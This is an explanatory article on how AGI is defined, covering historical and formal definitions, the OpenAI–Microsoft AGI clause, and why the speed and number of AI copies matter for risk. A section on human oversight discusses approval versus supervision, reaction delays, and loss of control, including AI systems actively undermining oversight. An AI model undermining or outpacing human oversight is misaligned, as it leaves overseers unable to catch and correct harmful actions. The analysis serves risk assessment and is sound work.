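# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined, and what changes when machines are faster and more numerous than people

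## The terms: AGI, copies, speed and human oversight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, not just a single task such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have said they intend to build it. Definitions differ on how well the machine must do, on which tasks and against which people, so informed people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

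Most definitions also leave out how fast the system works and how many copies can run at once. Both matter when assessing risk. A million machines with the abilities of an ordinary office worker, working through the night at many times office pace, would pose a greater risk than one working at that pace, even though no single machine would be cleverer.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known definition of AGI did mention speed. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper considers what happens to arms races when factories and armies no longer need people. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the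 work of a human mind in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

Gubrud also argued that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. The machine would not tire or lose concentration, and it would have direct access to calculators and databases. Its makers could copy it "without a 20-year educational process", limited only by manufacturing capacity, and could network the copies to work together on large problems. He offered this as a suggestion of what might be possible, and expected real systems to be only roughly human-like.

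The term spread by another route. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about powerful AI with broad abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other options less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used, implied that everyone else's work was "weak AI", and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new name also echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

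Sources differ slightly on the dates. Goertzel recalls the suggestion as coming in "2002 or so" and dates the book to 2005. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives 2001 and 2007, and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work. A history of the field on Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* page also dates the start of work on the book to 2001, so the earlier date for the name looks right.

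Unlike the earlier definition, the one in the 2007 book did not mention speed. It defined AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. Speed has not really returned to the definition since. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties that an AGI should match, but they leave out response speed because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. They still want evaluators to measure it everywhere, because a self-driving car that correctly identifies a hazard too late has failed.

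### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one kind of task, or a few. AGI has a human breadth of ability. Superintelligence far exceeds human ability across most domains. The three terms don't mark points on a single scale of intelligence because, as Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026, level of intelligence is a separate dimension from generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models, the kind of text-predicting network behind today's chatbots, were general but not very good. People could ask them almost anything, but the answers were often poor.

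Like the calculator, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, far outperform people in their own domains but cannot work outside them. AlphaGo would not become an AGI however much better it got at Go.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, places AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) very far apart. It uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The imagined experts get only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could win by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a lower bar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, requiring only that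 a system greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that equalled human experts at everything but surpassed them at nothing would fall between AGI and ASI, though Genewein and colleagues accept that one could arguably call it superintelligence too.

AI systems improve unevenly. Current models are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things. Waiting for AGI before worrying about harm could therefore be too late. A system's weakest skills determine when it counts as AGI, but the harm it could do may depend on its strongest skills, which may have passed the human level years earlier.

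### Models, copies and agents

Suppose a payments company wants AI to fix a bug in its software. It buys access to a *model*, a trained network stored as a file of very many numbers called weights. Training runs huge amounts of text and practice problems through the network and adjusts the weights after each batch, which takes a lot of hardware and time. Once training ends, the file can sit on a disk without doing anything.

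An operator runs the model by loading the file onto chips and giving it input. Each running instance, working on its own task, is a *copy*. It reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word memo is roughly 1,000 tokens. Today's language models mostly write one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. Tokens per second is therefore the obvious first measure of a copy's speed, but it is incomplete because one copy may need far more tokens than another to reach the same answer.

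So far the copy can only turn text into more text. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. Here the harness lets the copy open the company's code, run the tests and keep notes. An *agent* is a copy that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. In this case it reads the bug report, edits a file, runs the tests, and tries again when two of them fail.

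People can easily credit the model with something the harness did. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They admit it is strange that the same model then looks more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

Now suppose the company wants twenty bugs fixed at once. It needs either twenty engineers or twenty copies of a model, which the operator gets by loading the same file twenty times. Copying a file takes almost no effort, and the result is exact. Training the model costs the same whether one copy runs or a million do, but somebody has to pay to train each new person.

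Copying an AI can duplicate its experience as well as its skills. Genewein and colleagues compare an AI's code to DNA and the state of its memory to the experience of a lifetime, and point out that a computer can duplicate both. An agent that has spent a week learning the company's software could become twenty agents that know it equally well. The operator could also halt them on Friday and resume them on Monday, with nothing forgotten. A human expert can pass on a week's learning only by explaining it, which takes time and loses detail.

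Copying a model takes almost no resources, but each copy occupies chips and uses electricity while it works, so hardware limits how many can run together. Exact copies also have the original's faults as well as its skills. If the model handles currency conversion badly, so will twenty agents running it, and asking one to check another's work may not help much.

### Three ways to exceed a person

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, and the distinction is also useful for much less capable systems. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", as *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes from his book. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is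 "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses the analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Extra bakers help with a large order, but they do not get a single cake out of the oven any sooner. Similarly, a collective does best on work that divides into parts, and the larger it is, the more its members have to communicate. The guide gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one.

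Quality is harder to quantify. Bostrom compares it to the gap between humans and other animals, who differ in which problems they can solve at all. Although the three forms would differ in what they can do directly, he thought each could eventually lead to the others and so reach the same capabilities, since a fast enough mind, or a large enough group of minds, could work out how to build a better one.

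Hardware speed does not measure how fast a machine thinks. Gubrud wrote that electronic components pass signals a million times faster than neurons, and Bostrom wrote that they run ten million times faster. But a person and a computer may need very different numbers of elementary steps to reach the same conclusion, so the only way to compare their thinking speeds is to time both on the same task, at the same quality.

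The first two forms don't require any improvement in the quality of thinking. Faster chips would move a median-level AGI towards the first form, and more chips would move it towards the second, the collective form. But Bostrom's definition compares the collective form with current cognitive systems, which include companies, governments and whole scientific fields. A thousand artificial office workers would fall well short of the definition, though they would be a large addition to one company's workforce.

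*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* proposes restricting an AGI's memory, clock speed and electricity to keep it near human level, but concedes that a system with human-level speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

### What human oversight requires

From here on, human oversight means people's ability to see what a system does, to judge it, and to stop or correct it in time. Each part can fail separately. To see what the agent in the payments software does, the company needs a record of its actions that someone has time to read. To judge those actions, that person must be able to tell a sound repair from one that opens a hidden security hole, which may take as much skill as writing the repair. To stop the agent in time, somebody must reach a working switch before the money leaves the account. If an expert reads a complete log the next morning, the company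 can investigate the payment but can no longer stop it.

METR is a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. Its *AGI*, a short overview of definitions and impacts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating beyond human oversight. The cases range from people passively giving up oversight to systems actively undermining it. The passive case is easy to overlook because it doesn't require a hostile machine. In the passive case, output grows faster than people can review it, and they eventually approve things they have not read.

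People can oversee an AI agent by approving each action or by supervising it as it runs. With approval, the agent proposes an action, such as an edit, and waits for permission. This can block a mistake before it happens if the reviewer notices it, but the agent has to move at the reviewer's pace and loses most of the benefit of its speed. With supervision, the agent carries on while someone watches and steps in when something looks wrong. This keeps the speed, but its effectiveness depends on the delay between an action and an effective human response, a worry that the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised as early as 1960. If the agent finishes a harmful action within that delay, the supervisor can only deal with the consequences afterwards.

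A company that says a human oversees its agents could mean either approval or supervision. Many arrangements will mix the two, for example by requiring approval for every payment and supervision for ordinary code edits. This only works if someone has correctly decided beforehand which actions are dangerous.

### Leading systems in late 2026

The strongest systems already do work that would take skilled people a long time. Genewein and colleagues' list of results from 2026 includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. The claims about the proof, the manuscripts and the Linux work rest on OpenAI's own reports. OpenAI has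 suggested that its model Astra, released in September 2026, may be AGI or close to it. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

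## Choosing a definition of AGI

Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on what it can do and which definition people apply. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on learning ability, a psychological profile or a ladder of levels did not, and an economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so a newer system might get different results. But the definitions would probably still disagree, because they measure different things.

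Aguilera Briones notes that even a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side gets. Anyone interested in risk also has to ask how long the machine may take and how many copies may work on the task.

A definition of AGI is easier to choose once its purpose is clear. Two companies writing a contract need a criterion they can still apply in a dispute. A forecaster needs one that allows for partial progress, a researcher needs a goal that nobody can reach by a shortcut, and a regulator needs a warning early enough to act on.

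### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, later worked with Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines it informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expresses this definition mathematically.

On each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. According to Legg and Hutter, any game, problem or test seems to fit this format.

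The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
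- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.

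The weights are meant to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people continue with 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits all four numbers but continues with 58. An agent that habitually chose such explanations would do badly in most simple environments.

This measure gives sensible results for extreme cases. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would score higher, because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. Hutter had defined it earlier and proved several optimality results about it.

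This definition is therefore useful for theory. Nobody can calculate a real system's score, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) try to turn the definition into a practical test, and concede that doing so is not straightforward.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) also criticize the weights. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, they calculate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the total weight, so a brilliant agent that was careless with trivial problems would score badly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

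The formula does not account for speed. The environment waits for the agent to move, and V adds up rewards per turn, not per second. Two machines that make the same moves get the same score, even if one needs a microsecond for each move and the other needs a century. The formula does not account for the number of copies either, since a thousand copies that act through one output channel count as one agent.

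Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing time out of their definition of intelligence, calling resource limits in such a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if these limits are an unavoidable fact about the world, a definition needn't mention them. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. We also wouldn't call a rat with human problem-solving abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. They do count how many turns an agent needs to learn, so an agent that learns in fewer turns scores higher, regardless of how long it spends computing each one.

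That is a reasonable view of what "intelligence" means, but it makes the measure unsuitable for judging danger, which depends heavily on whether a system takes a century or a microsecond per move.

### Adding a clock

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought the omission was also a mistake about intelligence. They asked how a very slow agent could be as intelligent as a very quick one with the same results. They also pointed out that if computing time is ignored, building an intelligent machine looks much easier than it is, because a program could search through every possibility.

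Their alternative is a test that anyone can stop at any moment and that gives a better estimate the longer it runs. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that random behaviour earns zero on average. The test starts with the simplest environment and a time allowance of one microsecond, which grows by half after each environment. The complexity rises if the agent earned a positive reward and falls if it earned a negative one. The agent's score is its average reward over all the environments so far.

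Time makes the test harder to score. If the test added up rewards, a fast but dull agent could win by making a huge number of barely adequate moves. Averaging rewards over moves fixes this, but an agent could then move at random until it happened to be ahead and stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore make good early results count for less the longer an agent goes without moving.

A slow agent scores zero until the time allowed is long enough for it to respond. Someone who needs a second to respond will miss the first 35 environments, which together last about three seconds. After an hour, the test has run about 53 environments, so roughly two thirds of that person's results are zeros. After a year, it has run about 75, and nearly half the results are still zeros. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe correctly say that speed matters less the longer the test lasts, but under their growth rule its influence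 fades extremely slowly. They also give a version that leaves speed out by counting turns instead of seconds.

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) reviews a prototype of this approach that gave different kinds of subject the same exercises through different interfaces. It concludes that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

If speed and quality are combined into one number, a slow, brilliant system and a fast, mediocre one could get the same score while posing quite different risks, so a risk assessor would want speed and quality measured separately. The test still leaves out the number of copies, since it examines one agent at a time.

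### Efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. He argues that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce it at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. For example, a chess program may play superbly but be unable to learn draughts.

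By Chollet's definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. For example, the process that learns to play a game could count as intelligent, while the finished game-player is only that process's output.

He also gives a formula for how hard it is to generalise. Take the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples, and the shortest program that does well enough on the real test. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the second program that one would still have to write if one already had the first:

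GD = H(test solution | practice solution) / H(test solution)

H is again the length of the shortest program, and the vertical bar means "given". A value of 0 means the simplest solution to the practice examples already works on the test, so no adaptation was needed. A value near 1 means the practice examples gave almost no help.

Chollet illustrates the problem with points on a line. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 false and 0.15 true. The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on a test point of −0.1 whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores every example and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Preparing for surprises can mean keeping information that the simplest explanation leaves out, which is awkward for a measure like Legg and Hutter's that relies on Occam's razor.

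The two definitions also differ on what "general" means. Legg and Hutter wanted one absolute scale for all possible agents. Chollet thinks generality is always relative to some range of tasks, and that human intelligence is itself highly specialised. For example, people are close to optimal at finding the shortest route between a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest remaining point. He therefore calls aiming for AGI in an absolute sense conceptually unsound, and recommends aiming for human-like breadth and measuring it against people.

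This works well as a research goal because it discourages researchers from raising scores through ever more practice on known tasks. Chollet presents it as a useful guide, not as the one true definition. Yuri Gurevich's dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it.

Chollet's definition is less helpful for predicting a system's effects. A company that spends a billion dollars on inefficient training may still produce a model that can do an accountant's job or break into a power station, but the definition would rate that model low on intelligence. Chollet's central definition measures experience in situations, responses and feedback. It leaves out how long the system takes to think and how many copies of the finished program its owner runs.

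Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, had made resource limits central to his definition much earlier. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) quotes him as defining intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has limited memory and processing time, must deal with whatever situations arise, and works in real time. If someone finds the perfect way to avoid a falling branch ten seconds after it has landed, they have not adapted. Legg and Hutter had this definition in mind, among others, when they objected to resource limits.

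Wang's definition suits the design of systems that must act under pressure, but it sets no threshold for how much adaptation, or how quick a response, would make a system an AGI.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also treats intelligence as adaptation, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. This gives a recognisable target, and memorised answers are not enough to meet it because scientists have to find out things that nobody could have taught them. The drawback is that most people are not scientists, and a system could replace many of them without making a discovery. Bennett's description also doesn't distinguish between one machine that makes a discovery a year and a million machines that each make one a day.

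### Economic definitions and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition focuses on jobs, which employers, workers and finance ministries care about, rather than on minds. It also requires autonomy, so a tool that makes a human lawyer twice as productive would not qualify.

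The words "outperform" and "most" are ambiguous. "Outperform" could mean doing a job better, faster, or slightly worse at a hundredth of the price. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. Small changes of wording can shift forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two descriptions sound almost equivalent.

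For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a great deal of money depended on a term that OpenAI's charter had defined very loosely. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them.

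The companies seem to have tried to solve this by tying AGI to a profit figure. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the documents, the 2023 agreement would treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

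Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a strange test for generality. One popular narrow product could pass it, while a system that could do every job might fail if competitors had one too and drove prices down to cost. Because the reported wording referred to the *ability* to generate profits, the parties could still have argued about whether a system met the test before it had earned them.

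In October 2025 they changed the procedure. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it, Microsoft (2025) announced. Quite a lot still depended on the panel:

- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud service would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, the channel through which other software uses the models, until AGI.
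- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would stop being exclusive once AGI was reached, but they would continue through 2032 and include models made after AGI, with safety guardrails.

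A panel helps with OpenAI's conflict of interest, but it does not supply a criterion for AGI, and Microsoft's announcement did not include one. In February 2026 the two companies said the contractual definition and process were unchanged.

Two months later they abandoned the approach and settled on dates and a cap, despite having had seven years, excellent lawyers and strong incentives to define AGI. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its revenue payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the wording about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports outright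 that it is gone.

Unlike most other definitions, economic definitions take speed and number into account, but only indirectly. An operator who doubles the number of copies can sell more work and may earn more profit even if the model hasn't improved. Total sales and profit don't show whether the copies became better, faster or more numerous.

### Levels instead of a line

Several researchers at Google DeepMind, Legg among them, proposed replacing the single threshold with a ladder. Their *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) rates a system separately for how well it performs and how general it is. The performance ratings above "No AI" compare it with people:

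| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate English speakers. As Aguilera Briones notes, the paper put the leading language models on the lowest general level, Emerging AGI. Competent AGI corresponds to what most people had previously meant by AGI, and no public system had reached it at that time.

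A ladder of levels is good for describing progress, and a government could attach a different precaution to each level without waiting for agreement on when AGI has arrived. But someone must decide which tasks count and find a representative group of skilled people for each one. A single overall rating can also hide a dangerous strength, such as finding security flaws, when a system does poorly on other tasks.

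The percentiles compare a system's results with those of individuals. A system that writes a report in ten minutes gets the same rating as one that takes ten weeks to write an equally good report. Running a million copies of a system instead of one doesn't change its rating either. The top level covers everything above the best individual human, so it includes both a system slightly better than the world's best chemist and one that could outperform the entire chemical industry.

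### Comparing machines with people on a deadline

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale that compares machines with experts working to a deadline. A t-AGI does better than most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would sit exams, write short articles and give legal opinions. A one-month AGI would found companies, write large pieces of software and make scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would do basically everything, since people can almost always divide longer projects into parts.

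This definition makes partial progress visible, which forecasters need. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from one-hour AGIs. In the comments he guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. Another commenter expected slower growth at first, then faster growth once AI systems were doing much of the AI research. People can settle that kind of disagreement by measuring how quickly t grows.

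The scale depends on tasks of the same length being about equally hard for machines, and one commenter doubted this. He had spent a month or two working out the principles of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and could then answer questions about it in a second. He thought that a language model would find it easy to follow a very long novel but hard to build up a new set of concepts over the same period. Ngo replied that designing the lidar is a one-month task, and that it is unfair to test a machine on the specific questions one expert has been studying. He accepted that machines would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, but expected this to happen closer together than people would otherwise think.

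Ngo adds a second number for superhuman systems. A (t,n)-AGI outperforms any group of n people working together on a task for time t. When he thinks about superintelligence, he typically has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outperform all of humanity working together on a task for a year.

A (1 day, 100)-AGI is much more modest. It is compared with 100 people working for a day, who have 800 hours between them if each works for eight. The machine would not have to be a hundred times as good as one person, because how much the other 99 people add depends on the task.

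Reviewing a scientific paper is one of Ngo's one-day tasks. A single expert can check the main argument and a few details. A hundred experts could rederive every equation, rerun the analysis and read all the cited work, and the machine would have to produce a better review than theirs. Building an app is harder to divide among people. A hundred programmers with one day would spend much of it deciding how their parts fit together, so they would be easier to outperform than their number suggests.

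In a group of a hundred people, most cannot usefully help one writer with an essay, but each could write their own and the group could submit the best. In a negotiation, one person might speak while the others research the other side's finances. If an experiment takes twenty hours in an incubator, a hundred people will wait as long as one person would, although they can run more variants at the same time.

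The word "any" makes all of this harder, because the opposing team could be the hundred best reviewers or programmers in the world. Even a (1 day, 1)-AGI has to beat the best expert, while an ordinary one-day AGI only has to beat most experts.

A (1 day, 100)-AGI is also different from a (100 days, 1)-AGI, although both compete with a hundred person-days of work. One person with a hundred days can learn a new field and change plans after a failure in week three, which a hundred strangers with one day cannot do.

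All these limits apply to the people. Ngo says in the comments that he is comparing what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. He also sets aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He suggests that the principled approach would be to ask what fraction of the world's computing power a task needs. He expects this to matter little in most cases, because a system that can do a task at all will almost always be able to do it with a negligible fraction.

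That may be right about whether a task is possible, but it leaves out much of what matters for risk. Suppose an operator has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI system. If one copy could meet the (1 day, 100) standard in ten minutes, the operator would have the equivalent of 10,000 expert teams, each finishing a day's work every ten minutes. If meeting the standard took all 10,000 copies working together for a week, the system would still be a (1 day, 100)-AGI, but the operator would have the equivalent of only one slow team.

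Anyone using Ngo's notation for safety should also state how long the machine takes and how many copies it needs. The definition of superintelligence from Genewein and colleagues already specifies the time, ten years for the experts and about one year for the machine, but not the number of copies.

### Whether to drop the term

Some researchers think the effort to define AGI is misplaced. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that the field should stop treating AGI as its "north-star goal", because people who use the same word tend to assume they share a goal when they don't. They said the word also makes choices about values, such as whose work counts as valuable, look like technical ones. They would prefer several specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

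Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", object that AGI is not a milestone anyone can act on. They think new technology changes an economy as organisations learn to use it, which takes years or decades. A hospital or a ministry would therefore learn very little about what to do right away from an announcement that a laboratory had built AGI.

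Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has questioned the separation of cognitive from physical skill in recent definitions. It is not clear that human abilities divide so neatly, though the separation is convenient for software companies. Ngo's list of cognitive tasks includes running scientific experiments, which often requires manual work and a sense of when the equipment is malfunctioning. Bennett reports Mitchell's view that only long-term scientific investigation will settle the debate. Aguilera Briones is less hopeful, because "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, and better evidence about machines won't make people agree on what to praise.

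The usual reply is that a vague threshold can still guide planning. Drivers know to check their headlights before dusk, even though nobody can name the minute dusk begins. Genewein and colleagues likewise examine how AI might develop beyond the human level "independent of when humanity hits this milestone". Even Aguilera Briones accepts that research on the behavior and risks of AI systems can continue without the label.

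This defence seems right for preparation, because a government can train inspectors and fund research without knowing the date or the exact threshold. It works poorly when AGI is a trigger and somebody must pay, stop or hand over control at a definite moment. "Dusk" is too vague for that, and traffic laws often specify a number of minutes after sunset instead. Someone writing a trigger should be just as precise and specify the skill, the level, the time and the number of copies.

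| Purpose | Definition to use | Main weakness | What to add about speed and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A date or a sum of money; if the parties insist on AGI, an economic definition with an independent panel | Profit depends on prices and competition as well as ability | Usually nothing, since both already affect earnings |
| Forecast | t-AGI, with a fixed list of tasks | Tasks of equal length may not be equally hard for machines | The time the machine takes and the copies it uses |
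| Safety trigger | (t,n)-AGI or the levels, applied to each dangerous skill separately | Somebody must identify the dangerous skills in advance | A time limit for the machine, the copies needed per task, and the copies the operator could run |
| Research goal | Chollet's learning efficiency for building systems; universal intelligence for proofs | A system that learns inefficiently can still have large effects | Computing time and hardware used per task |

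## Testing whether a given system is AGI

Suppose a company announces that its new model is AGI, and a regulator must decide whether to believe it. The regulator should settle five things before seeing any results, because each can change the answer and the company will have preferences about all of them.

1. Choose the definition. A test of whether a system can replace employees reveals little about how efficiently it learns.
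2. Choose the people to compare it with. A system may know more tax law than a random adult and less than every tax lawyer.
3. Specify the system, which means the model, the harness and tools around it, and how much the tester may spend on each task.
4. Find tasks that the developer could not have used in training, and have people attempt the same ones under the same conditions.
5. Decide how to combine the scores. An average and a minimum can point to opposite conclusions.

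### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn a definition of AGI into a score. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities. Psychologists built it from over a century of test results by working out which skills tend to go together, and most major IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten broad abilities 10% each, so a system with full marks in all ten scores 100% and counts as AGI.

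| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
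| Total | 27% | 57% |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and remember it later. Sample tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained that week. GPT-5 scored zero on every part of this ability.

Operators can work around the gap by feeding weeks of notes back into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a weakness. They argue that the workaround is expensive and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone interested only in what the deployed system can do might still give it credit for good notes, so the tester has to say in advance whether the software around the model counts as part of the system.

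GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. At that rate a model would reach 100% in early 2029, but there is little reason to trust this extrapolation, because scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve between the two models. Those three areas account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 is missing.

The score is also out of date. In August 2026 the website *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra's release, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher in a good harness, especially on memory, but highly doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

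Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed exam, and let evaluators use the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to train for, but grading takes judgement, so two graders may arrive at different totals. A score of 100% is also a higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of everything on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this is different from having a college degree.

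### What a different average changes

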